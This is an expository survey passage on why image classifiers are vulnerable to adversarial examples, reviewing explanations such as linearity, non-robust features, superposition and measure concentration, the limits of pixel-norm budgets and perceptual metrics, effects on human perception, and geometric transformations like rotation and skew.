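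The group ran the test on a small MNIST network, a ResNet-9 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. For each network, the curves of success against budget nearly coincided after the budget was rescaled by this factor. The rule held only partly under $L_1$ limits. Fawzi and colleagues had found that noise had to be ten times longer when it could use only 1% of the dimensions, which is one case of the $L_2$ version of the rule. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), by Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, gives the geometric reason, which is that a random subspace of $d$ dimensions captures about $\sqrt{d/n}$ of the gradient's length.

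This is good evidence for linearity close to the image, because the prediction was numerical and held for three quite different networks. However, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) object in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that linearity doesn't explain why PGD beats a single gradient step, which would already be optimal if the score were truly linear. Their objection rules out exact linearity, but not approximate linearity over short distances.

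A more serious gap is that linearity alone does not explain why training would produce weights that make a classifier vulnerable. Having many dimensions makes it vulnerable only if it gives real weight to many patterns that an attacker can alter with small changes. Suppose someone enlarges every picture by copying each pixel into a block of four, and a linear classifier gives each copy a quarter of the old weight. The scores stay the same, and the attacker must change each value by as much as before, even though there are four times as many values.

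### Predictive features that people do not use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) argues that training leads classifiers to use any pattern that helps predict the label, including faint ones that people do not notice. Some of these patterns are "non-robust", meaning that they predict the class well on ordinary images, but a small deliberate change to an image can make them indicate a different class.

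Their best-known experiment trains a network on images whose labels look wrong to people. The group added noise to each image so that an existing network assigned it to another class, then used that class as the label. For example, a dog picture altered so that the network classified it as a cat was labelled "cat". Gorton and Lewis (2025) recount in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that a new network trained on these images nevertheless classified ordinary ones correctly. The visible dog could not have taught the new network anything useful about cats, so the noise must have contained something that real cat pictures also contain.

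The experiment shows that some adversarial noise carries real information about the class, but it doesn't show how much of the noise does or what makes a feature fragile. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, argue that fragility depends on how the network stores a feature, so the same pattern could be robust in one network and fragile in another.

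### Features stored in overlapping directions

Inside a network, each layer represents an image as a list of numbers, and researchers often treat a feature such as "has fur" as a direction in that space. A layer with 20 numbers has room for only 20 perpendicular directions. It can store 100 features if the directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. Reading off feature $j$ then gives

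$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction, of length 1. The sum is leakage from the other features. An ordinary image activates few features, so the leakage stays small. An attacker can activate many at once. If 50 features each overlap with a target by 0.1, raising each of them by only 0.1 moves the target's reading by 0.5.

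Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on a toy model that compresses 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructs them. When features were rarer, the model stored more of them in overlapping directions, and vulnerability generally rose with the overlap. Adversarial training reduced both. On ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier, they could only measure overlap indirectly, by training a second network to break the internal signals down into separate features. The second network reconstructed the signals of more robust classifiers more accurately, which they took as a sign of less overlap. However, a classifier's signals might also be easier to reconstruct because it discards fine detail, regardless of how it stores its features.

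Stevinson and colleagues built an artificial task in which a formula gives the true class, so a program can check both conditions for an adversarial example. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts at each limit on the size of the change produced no adversarial examples. With 30 classes in 10 dimensions, attacks succeeded, and the direction of their changes closely matched the one predicted from the overlaps (a cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match).

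Their results on real images are weaker. They trained vision transformers, a type of image network, on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the final scores, and tested whether the overlaps in the last layer predicted an attack's side effects on classes other than its source and target. With two dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation was 0.89, but the network classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly. With ten dimensions, clean accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. The group concludes that overlap is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

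Elimadi (2026) tries to combine the two accounts in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* In a toy model with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features. The design nearly guarantees this outcome. Elimadi set the weak features to values of at most 0.2, while the attack's budget, a tenth of the average input length, is nearly 1 in the sparsest setting. The attacker can therefore change a weak feature by several times its maximum value, so no network could rely on it.

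### Geometry that would apply to every classifier

Another argument does not depend on how networks work. In many dimensions, most of the volume of a sphere or a cube lies close to any set that fills half of it. This is called concentration of measure. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied artificial data on two concentric spheres. They proved that any model that misclassifies a small constant share of such data is vulnerable to changes of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions.

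Shafahi, Huang and colleagues extended the argument to images in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018). Suppose a classifier assigns less than half of the cube $[0,1]^n$ to a class. Then a random image of that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within $L_2$ distance $\varepsilon$, with probability at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

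Here $U$ is the highest density of the class anywhere in the cube. If the class spreads evenly over the whole cube, $U$ is 1, and a distance of 1 already gives a probability of 99.3%. The formula does not include the number of dimensions, although the typical distance between random images grows with that number.

Natural images do not spread evenly, however. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, estimated how little of the cube an image class occupies. They added rotated, cropped and filtered copies to have enough pictures, then drew the tightest box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images vary. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the box had an average volume of about $e^{-0.80n}$.

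If a class fits in such a box, its density must reach $e^{0.80 \times 3072}$, a number with more than a thousand digits. The theorem then guarantees nothing unless $\varepsilon$ exceeds about $\sqrt{0.80 \times 3072/\pi} \approx 28$, which is more than the distance of 22.6 between two random images. At higher resolutions the classes occupied an even smaller share of the cube. The box estimates are rough, but even if the exponent were ten times too large, the theorem would still guarantee nothing at $\varepsilon = 1.74$.

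The theorem is correct, but we can conclude almost nothing about photographs from it. Pal, Sulam and Vidal proved in 2023 that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class concentrates in an exponentially small volume, and natural images appear to meet that condition. A condition that guarantees a robust classifier also requires the classes to lie far enough apart, and nobody knows how to check this for real images. People can still recognize most attacked pictures, which suggests that robust classification is possible.

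### Networks with random weights

Some theorems leave out the data and consider networks straight after initialisation, when every weight is still random. For fully connected networks, theorems published between 2020 and 2023 showed that adversarial examples exist very close to the input, with progressively fewer restrictions on layer widths. Daniely and Mehalel proved the corresponding result for convolutional networks in February 2026. They showed that, for a fixed input, one gradient step of bounded length changes the answer of a random two-class network with probability at least 0.95. The bound does not grow with the size of the image, whereas the image's own $L_2$ length typically grows with the square root of the number of values in it.

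The core of the proof needs three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

- The output at the starting image is no larger than some constant $a$.
- The slope there is at least some constant $C$.
- Within a distance of $2a/C$, the gradient changes by at most $C/3$, so the slope stays above $2C/3$.

Moving the input a distance of $2a/C$ in the direction that pushes the output toward zero therefore changes the output by at least $\frac{2a}{C}\times\frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3}$, which is more than $a$, so the sign flips. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, layer widths that do not grow much, and smooth activation functions. It excludes ReLU, the most common activation function, although the pair conjecture that similar ideas would work for it.

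The theorem shows that vulnerability need not come from the data. A convolutional network starts with a decision boundary close to almost any given input, and ordinary training would have to push that boundary away. The theorem does not cover trained networks, which are the ones people use. An untrained network's answers mean nothing, and its outputs are small because it has learned no margin, while training is meant to enlarge margins.

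### The dimension of a class region

Salvatore and colleagues define a trained network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images in the cube to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from uniform random noise and change the pixels step by step to raise the probability of the class, stopping once it passes 0.9.

They estimate the dimension of the samples with the participation ratio,

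$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th principal direction. If the variance is equal in ten directions and zero in all others, the ratio is 10. If one direction holds nearly all the variance, it is close to 1. The group compared the results with natural images of the same classes. Two of their tests used CLIP, a network that matches pictures to captions. In those they replaced the 0.9 threshold with a high similarity to a caption.

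| Network | Values per image | Effective dimensions, network's class | Effective dimensions, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, 32 by 32 pixels | 3,072 | about 2,650 | about 10 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

Almost all the sampled images look like noise to people. For CLIP, the set of images for a caption of random letters had the same dimension as the set for "a photo of a bedroom". Since volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, the group concludes that networks assign to a class exponentially many images that people would not. They call this exponential misalignment and propose it as the origin of adversarial examples, because a class region that extends in nearly every direction of image space comes close to every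 image.

A million samples of pure uniform noise, the number that the group used, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, close to the 3,060 reported for the sampled "cats". The "cats" are therefore statistically almost the same as the noise from which they started, so the search hardly had to change the noise. This shows how short the distance is from noise to an image that the network classifies as a cat. The dimension and the distance come from the same searches, so they are not independent measurements.

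The comparison with people is also uneven, because the figure of 10 describes photographs in a dataset, not everything that a person would call a cat. A person still sees a cat when every pixel has a little noise, so the set of images that people call cats also extends at least a short way in all 3,072 directions.

To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues model a class region as an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions, placed at random in a space of $D$ dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image is approximately

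$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac d6} - R\right\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, each of which adds 1/6. The second covers the directions that it does span. There the image lies about $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre, and the ellipsoid reaches out a distance $R$ to meet it.

With $D$ = 3,072, a 10-dimensional ellipsoid lies at a squared distance of at least about 500. For a full-dimensional ellipsoid with radii between 6 and 30, the group's simulation gives a squared distance of about 50. That is an $L_2$ distance of about 7.1, four times the 1.74 that an 8/255 limit allows. With the same radii, the formula gives a squared distance of only about 11, because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere. The resulting distance of 3.3 is still nearly twice what the 8/255 limit allows.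 The toy model therefore puts class regions close together, but not close enough to account for the attacks it is meant to explain.

In this model, a region must have high dimension to lie close to a typical random image, but high dimension is not enough. A region must span at least 3,054 of the 3,072 directions to come within 1.74 on average. At full dimension, the first term of the formula vanishes and the distance depends only on the radius. A full-dimensional ball of radius 1 would still lie more than 21 from a typical random image. The ellipsoid model does not explain why the class regions of real networks come much closer, with measured squared distances that fall towards zero as the dimension rises.

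Part of the gap arises because the model's distance is to an image that scores above 90% for one chosen class. An ordinary attack is easier, since any wrong class will usually do and it only has to score highest. Requiring a particular wrong class makes a limited difference. In the experiments of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues at 400 by 400 pixels, it made the necessary change about 1.5 to 2 times as long.

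The main test uses 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. As robust accuracy rises, the average dimension of the class regions falls from about 3,060 to about 250 for the most robust networks. The squared distance from random noise to these regions grows from near zero to about 600. Distances from natural images follow the same pattern and are slightly shorter. In the most robust networks, a few samples from the lowest-dimensional regions are recognisable as animals. One network with a robust accuracy of 71.07% produced a horse, a dog and a deer from regions with between 80 and 140 effective dimensions. A smaller test on ImageNet networks found the same trends.

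The pattern is clear but not smooth. One network with a robust accuracy of 43.21%, more than half of the best in the test, still has very large class regions, of between 1,397 and 3,016 dimensions. At the other end, the formula implies that a region of 250 dimensions should lie at a distance of more than 21 from a random image. Yet the best network on the leaderboard still misclassifies about a fifth of the images it had classified correctly after changes of at most 1.74, so distance from noise is an imperfect guide to how close photographs lie to a boundary.

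A correlation across networks can show that dimension and robustness are related, but not what causes the relationship. Adversarial training pushes boundaries away from images, which could produce both the smaller regions and the higher robust accuracy. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce dimension.

### Whether higher resolution raises vulnerability

If the number of dimensions drives vulnerability, higher-resolution images should be easier to attack. MNIST and ImageNet differ in content and task as well as resolution, so comparing them cannot test this. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead shrank the same images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side and trained separate networks at each size. They used three datasets: 15 kinds of vegetable seed, 30 dishes, and pictures from 10 AI image generators, where the task is to name the generator. With four network designs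 and four training or defence methods for each dataset and size, they trained 192 networks.

For each network, they looked for the smallest perturbation, measured as mean squared error per value, that fooled it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, this error fell about 6-fold for the dishes, 15-fold for the seeds and more than 20-fold for the generated pictures as the images grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side. They conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as dimension increases.

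The conclusion depends on how one measures a change. The number of values per image rises 39-fold over the same range, so a smaller change per value can still add up to a longer change overall. Converting their errors gives:

| Pictures | Change per value, 64 pixels | Change per value, 400 pixels | Total $L_2$, 64 pixels | Total $L_2$, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 levels | 1.7 levels | 2.9 | 4.6 |
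| Dishes | 4.5 levels | 1.9 levels | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated pictures | 2.2 levels | 0.5 levels | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The change per value is a root mean square, in levels out of 256. At high resolution, the attacker needs a fainter pattern but usually a greater total $L_2$ distance. For an ordinary ResNet-50 that identifies which AI generator made an image, however, the total fell from about 0.29 to 0.16.

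The change per value is the better measure of visibility and, in principle, the fairer one. If the sharper pictures only repeated each pixel in a block, a classifier that averaged the blocks would need the same change per value at every size. The change needed actually falls as the pictures get larger, which means that these networks respond to fine detail that an attacker can exploit. The effect is strongest for the generated pictures, where the useful clues may themselves be faint.

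Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the role of dimension. First, the CLIP networks shrink every large picture to 224 by 224 pixels before a fixed encoder processes it. Between 256 and 400 pixels the encoder receives no extra detail, yet for the dishes the necessary error still fell by almost half. Some of the effect may come from the resizing or from the final layers, which the group trained separately for each size. Second, adversarial training used 200 steps of size 0.01 at every resolution. If each step had an $L_2$ length of 0.01, as in the usual version of the attack, the changes to the training images could not exceed a length of 2. A change of that length is about six times weaker per value at 400 pixels than at 64. The ordinary networks also became more vulnerable per value, so adversarial training cannot account for the whole trend.

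### Which explanations can hold together

Most of these explanations cover different aspects of the same network. Near-linearity describes how many small changes add up to a large change in score. Predictive but fragile features would explain why training puts weight on patterns that people ignore, and overlapping storage would explain why changing unrelated patterns also changes the score. Together, all three could produce a class region that lies close to almost every image. The features explanation also suggests why robust networks have lower-dimensional regions. If faint patterns no longer count as evidence, the search has to produce large, animal-like shapes, and these dominate the variance of the samples.

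In its strongest form, concentration of measure implies that no classifier can be robust, which conflicts with the other explanations. It also seems to differ from near-linearity on attacks that can change only $d$ of an image's $n$ dimensions. Godfrey and colleagues read Shafahi and colleagues' analysis as implying that the $L_2$ budget needed does not depend on $d$. Near-linearity predicts that the budget grows by a factor of $\sqrt{n/d}$, and the measurements follow that rule. Godfrey and colleagues do not call this a refutation, because Shafahi and colleagues' analysis rests on inequalities that may be loose.

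If fragile features in the data cause the vulnerability, a network with enough dimensions to store every feature without overlap should remain vulnerable until someone removes those features or trains against them. Adding dimensions should help, even with the same data, if the cause is overlap between stored features. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, having enough dimensions removed the vulnerability entirely. However, in their vision transformer with 384 dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes and the weakest regularisation, overlap in the last layer predicted little of the attacks' side effects, with a correlation of 0.14. This is evidence against the last layer being the main source of vulnerability in ordinary networks, but earlier layers store many more features, which could still overlap.

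Testing Salvatore and colleagues' hypothesis would require training a network to lower the dimension of its class regions directly, without showing it any attacked images. If robust accuracy rose, dimension would be a cause of vulnerability. If the network stayed just as easy to fool, the lower dimension would be a by-product of whatever adversarial training changes.

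## Where pixel distance and visual similarity disagree

Every budget so far rests on the assumption that a small pixel distance means an unchanged picture. But two pictures can be close in pixel distance and show different things, so a norm ball can contain changes that alter the true label. It can also leave out harmless changes, because some pictures that look alike are far apart in pixel distance.

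### Pictures that look alike but lie far apart

Take a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels with vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately black (0) and white (1). Slide it sideways by one pixel and put the column that falls off one edge back in at the other. A person sees the same stripes, but every black pixel is now white and every white pixel black. All 1,024 values have changed by 1, so

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = 1, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{1024} = 32.$$

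No two images of this size can be further apart. Noise of 8/255 gives an $L_2$ distance of at most 32 × 0.0314, or about 1. A plain mid-grey square is at a distance of 16, half as far from the original as the shifted stripes. An $L_\infty$ ball around the original that is large enough to include the shifted stripes would include every possible image. If the stripes are eight pixels wide, the same shift changes only an eighth of the pixels, but the distance is still $\sqrt{128}$, or about 11.

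Photographs have softer edges, but they behave in much the same way. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured how much a slight rotation and shift changed two CIFAR-10 pictures, a dog and a horse, that a network then mislabeled. In each picture, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, and the $L_2$ distance from the original was at least 15.83, about nine times the maximum possible when each value can change by at most 8/255.

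Training against noise gives little protection against small shifts in pixel position. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) tested a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist noise of 8/255. The network kept 49.0% accuracy under that noise but only 4.8% under StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of adding noise.

Covering noise and displacement separately is not enough either. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues proved in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) that combining a little noise with a little displacement produces images that neither can produce alone, if the picture has both flat and high-contrast areas. Displacement changes almost nothing in a clear sky, where neighbouring pixels are alike, but at a sharp edge it can turn a black pixel white, which faint noise cannot do.

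### Pictures that lie close together but look different

Sharif and colleagues also tested the opposite failure, with 399 participants. Each participant chose one of ten labels for each of 25 images. One group saw only original pictures, a second saw attacked versions meant to look unchanged, and a third saw versions meant to mislead people as well as the network. A team member made the misleading digits by hand in a photo editor. For the CIFAR-10 pictures, the team used a gradient attack guided by SSIM, a similarity score that compares local brightness, contrast and structure. They raised the score to keep a picture recognisable and lowered it to make it less so.

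| Limit on the change | Pictures | People's accuracy, originals | Meant to look unchanged | Meant to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$, 4% to 5% of pixels on average | 75 digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| $L_2$ of 6 | 100 from CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| $L_\infty$ of 0.1 | 100 from CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The digits are the clearest case. People were almost as confident about the edited digits as about the originals (4.19 against 4.47 on a five-point scale), so they were seeing a different digit rather than guessing at an unclear one. For the misleading CIFAR-10 pictures, confidence fell to about 3, which suggests that many had become hard to make out. The limits on changes to the colour images are also large. An $L_\infty$ limit of 0.1 is about three times 8/255, and an $L_2$ limit of 6 is twelve times the one RobustBench uses.

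*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* classifies 727 CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255 as invalid. In 39% of these, most of the raters gave the same wrong label as the network. The others no longer showed any clear object. Excluding all 727 would raise the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The count is rough because the only human raters were three members of the research team.

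### When the label changes and the answer does not

A norm ball that contains pictures of another class creates a different kind of error. Suppose someone changes an 8 into a 3 within the budget, and the classifier still answers "8". The image is not an adversarial example as defined here, because its true label has changed. The classifier is wrong all the same, this time because it failed to react. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, built such images from MNIST digits without consulting any classifier:

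1. Take a digit, such as an 8.
2. Rotate and shift the training images of all the other digits slightly, and find the one that comes closest to it, such as a 3.
3. Change the 8 towards that 3. Under an $L_0$ limit, group the differing pixels into clusters and copy over only as many clusters as it takes. Under an $L_\infty$ limit, use the whole budget.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues extended the experiment in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them chose the same new digit. The $L_0$ version succeeded on 55 of 100 images, changing about 26 pixels in each. The $L_\infty$ version succeeded on 21 at a limit of 0.3 and on 37 at 0.4. A person using an image editor succeeded on 88% of the digits at the 0.4 limit.

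The group then tested these images on a network with a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. The network gave the original label to 96% of the 100 automatically altered digits, but it agreed with people on only 63%. It agreed with people on 12% of the hand-edited digits. The proof behind the 87% is correct, but many images within the 0.4 limit should have received a different label from the original.

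### Why training with too large a ball makes this worse

Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the distance from an image $x$ to the nearest image with a different true label. If a classifier labels $x$ correctly and gives the same label everywhere in a ball around $x$ with radius greater than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, it must mislabel that nearest image. Better training cannot fix this, because any classifier that meets the training goal makes the error. With a smaller radius, the classifier may still fail on harmless changes outside the ball, such as the shifted stripes. No radius prevents both errors when some harmless change is larger than the smallest label-changing one.

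The extreme case, as Jacobsen and colleagues point out, is a classifier that gives every image the same label, so no perturbation can change its answer. A more realistic case is a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white at 0.5. It is extremely stable, because changing a pure black or white pixel by up to 0.4 has no effect. If someone draws the missing strokes of a 4 onto a 1 in grey, at a strength of 0.4, a person can read the 4, but rounding erases the new strokes and the rest of the classifier still receives the original 1.

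Tramèr and colleagues measured the effect by training networks with $L_\infty$ limits from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger limits agreed with people less often on the label-changing digits. Even a network trained with a limit of 0.2 did worse than an ordinary one on digits altered by 0.3 or more.

Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem. MNIST digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white, so the test set contains no faint extra strokes. A network can therefore score well using cues that are very stable but have little to do with a digit's shape. One such cue is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, which predicts an 8 fairly well. When the group also rotated and shifted the training digits, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large limits still did worse than an ordinary network.

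All these measurements come from MNIST, with budgets about ten times 8/255. The group chose MNIST because no other dataset had networks that resisted such large changes. The same error should appear on photographs as networks become more robust. The roughly 280 misleading CIFAR-10 images from 2024 suggest that the standard budget already exceeds $\varepsilon^*$ for some pictures.

### Wasserstein distance

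One proposed replacement measures how far brightness has to move. Scale two grey images so that the values in each add up to 1, and treat each image as a heap of sand spread over the grid. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other:

$$W(x,x') = \min_{\pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij}\,c_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j \pi_{ij} = x_i, \quad \sum_i \pi_{ij} = x'_j.$$

Here $\pi_{ij}$ is the amount of brightness that moves from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$, and $c_{ij}$ is the distance between them. For the shifted stripes, all the brightness moves by one pixel, so the distance is 1. Shifting a small object on a black background by ten pixels gives ten times the distance of a one-pixel shift, whereas the $L_2$ distance stops growing once the old and new positions no longer overlap.

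Wasserstein distance still does not match human judgement. Shifting a whole digit by one pixel gives a distance of 1 and is harmless. Moving a tenth of its ink by five pixels gives a distance of only 0.5, but could turn an 8 into a 3 by opening its left side. Scaling images to the same total brightness also hides changes in exposure, since a photograph and a copy at half the brightness become identical. Attackers can search a Wasserstein ball much as they search a norm ball. In 2019 Wong, Schmidt and Kolter adapted PGD to do this, using Sinkhorn iterations, a fast approximate method, to project images back into the ball.

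### Learned perceptual distances

Sharif and colleagues guided their attacks with SSIM, an older score meant to match human vision, which equals 1 for identical images. The slightly rotated horse scores only 0.36 against the original, yet the same researchers found two pictures of different animals that score 0.89.

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares two images inside a neural network instead. Each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called activations, at every position in the image. LPIPS rescales each list to length 1, divides by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, and joins everything into one long vector $\phi(x)$. The distance is

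$$d(x,x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2.$$

If the activations at one position are (3, 4) for one image and (4, 3) for the other, they become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.28 apart. Doubling all the activations would not change this distance. The original version also weights the activations to fit human judgements of similarity, but Laidlaw and colleagues left the weights out.

One study compared LPIPS with human judgments, using seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. Participants saw an original and an attacked image for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and reported whether the two were the same. Across about 14,000 answers, the share of "different" responses had a correlation of 0.94 with the average LPIPS distance computed with AlexNet. But this correlation is between averages for whole attacks, so it provides little evidence about whether LPIPS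 is right for any single picture.

An attacker can also use LPIPS as the limit. The strongest attack by Laidlaw and colleagues raises the score of a wrong class, with a penalty whenever the LPIPS distance exceeds the bound. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it cut the accuracy of the most robust network they tested to 2.4%. Training against a faster version of this attack gave 32.5% accuracy against five other kinds of attack combined, including noise, displacement and recolouring. Training against $L_2$ noise gave 12.3%. On CIFAR-10, however, one version of the training scored 21.9% against four combined attacks, hardly better than the 21.4% from training on those attacks directly. Another version reached 27.8%, but its accuracy on unaltered images was only 71.6%, compared with 84.0% for direct training.

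Because LPIPS is computed by a neural network, it has adversarial examples too. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) started from sets of three images, each with a reference and two distorted copies. They kept the 12,227 sets in which every human rater had picked the same copy as closer to the reference, then added faint noise to that copy until the measure ranked it as the more distant one. Every measure they tested could be attacked successfully, and attacks made for LPIPS also worked on others. The noise raises the distance although the picture looks the same, so an LPIPS ball would leave out harmless images. The reverse error is worse for a robustness test, because the ball would include visibly changed images that have a small distance. Their experiment does not measure how often that happens.

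Constructing a perfect distance is also, in theory, as hard as solving the classification problem. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images with its own label than to any image with a different label. A classifier with such a distance could store one labelled example of each class and label every new image correctly by finding the nearest example. A robustness test doesn't need a distance this strict, since two different cats don't have to be close together. But the hard part is reflecting where the true label changes, and even a distance that worked only near each image would have to do that.

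### Whether adversarial noise affects people

The first condition in the definition assumes that people judge images consistently. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), tested this on 38 people. They blurred the input to ten networks to imitate the eye, then computed noise that fooled all ten at once. Participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by high-contrast patterns that cut off further processing. They then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The noise was strong, at 32 levels out of 256.

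People made more mistakes with the adversarial noise than with the same noise turned upside down, which has the same strength and texture but hardly affects networks. In a further test, participants saw a picture of something else, such as an aeroplane, and still had to answer "cat" or "dog". Their answers matched the noise's target class more often than chance would predict, which ruled out the explanation that the noise merely hides details. People without a time limit still generally recognised the original object, so the noise misled hurried viewers without changing the true label.

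*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports later experiments with no time limit, in which people saw two versions of the same picture side by side. In one experiment with 389 participants, the noise pushed one version towards, say, "cat" and the other towards "truck". People tended to pick the first when asked which looked more like a cat, and the second when asked which looked more like a truck. Even with noise of 2 levels, the effect was reliable but tiny. People chose in the predicted direction 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that wasn't used to make the noise. When people only had to name the object in a single picture, they made few errors even at 16 levels.

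The effect is far larger if the noise comes from a robust network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people 224 by 224 pictures of animals for 200 milliseconds and offered nine possible answers. At an $L_2$ budget of 30, noise made with an adversarially trained network changed about 90% of people's answers, while noise from an ordinary network changed hardly any. When the noise targeted a particular animal, people reported that animal 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. The budget is about two and a half times the largest $L_2$ change that a per-pixel limit of 8/255 allows at this resolution. It is also doubtful that these people were fooled, because if an altered dog now looks like a bird to most viewers, its true label has arguably changed,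 as it had for the edited digits.

Researchers disagree about how much people and ordinary networks have in common. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone reported that people can often anticipate the label a network will give, even to images that look like television static. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that the agreement was weak and came largely from educated guesses based on features such as colour. The agreement fell almost to chance once they controlled the choice of images and answers. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes an attempt to steer particular individuals using networks fine-tuned on people's answers, although fine-tuning on one person's answers improved the predictions by only about 2%.

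Adversarial noise affects people too, but much less than it affects ordinary networks. Noise that is made with an ordinary network and changes pixels by only a few levels can sway people's answers in a forced choice, but it doesn't change what they see when they have time to look, so the first condition still holds. Noise made with a robust network is a bigger problem for the definition because it can make the picture look like something else. As networks get better at resisting meaningless noise, successful attacks on them more often have to change what people see too.

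## How skewing, rotation and a change of camera angle mislead classifiers

A classifier that recognises an upright photograph may mislabel it after a ten-degree tilt or a skew, even though it still shows the same thing. It may also mislabel a photograph of the same scene taken from slightly further to the side. These geometric transformations move the content of an image, so the new image lies outside any norm ball of useful size around the original. They also leave an attacker with very few choices, since a rotation combined with a shift has only three adjustable numbers, compared with 3,072 for noise on a CIFAR-10 picture.

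### How a program builds a transformed image

A program could move every pixel to its new position, but the pixels would land between the points of the new grid and leave gaps. Image software therefore works backwards. For each pixel of the output image, it does the following:

1. Apply the inverse transformation to the pixel's position $(u, v)$. This gives the matching point $(u_0, v_0)$ in the original.
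2. Average the four original pixels around that point, giving more weight to the nearer ones. This is bilinear interpolation.
3. If the point lies outside the original frame, fill in something else, such as black or a mirror image of the nearby content.

Suppose the point lies a fraction $a$ of the way from the left-hand pixels to the right-hand ones, and a fraction $b$ of the way from the upper pixels to the lower ones. The new value is then

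$$(1-a)(1-b)\,x_{\text{upper left}} + a(1-b)\,x_{\text{upper right}} + (1-a)\,b\,x_{\text{lower left}} + ab\,x_{\text{lower right}}.$$

A point sampled halfway between a black pixel and a white one comes out mid-grey, so the transformation slightly blurs fine detail as well as moving it.

### Rotation, skewing and perspective

Measure positions from the centre of the image. Rotation by an angle $\theta$ and skewing by a factor $k$ each multiply a point's position, written as a column, by a 2 by 2 matrix:

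$$M_{\text{rotate}} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{skew}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & k \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Rotating by $-\theta$ undoes a rotation by $\theta$, and skewing by $-k$ undoes a skew by $k$. With $k = 0.2$, the top and bottom edges of a 32-pixel image each slide 3.2 pixels, in opposite directions. This skew is nearly equivalent to a 5.7-degree rotation combined with a 10% stretch along one diagonal and a 10% squeeze along the other. A test that only rotates images therefore misses the stretch and squeeze.

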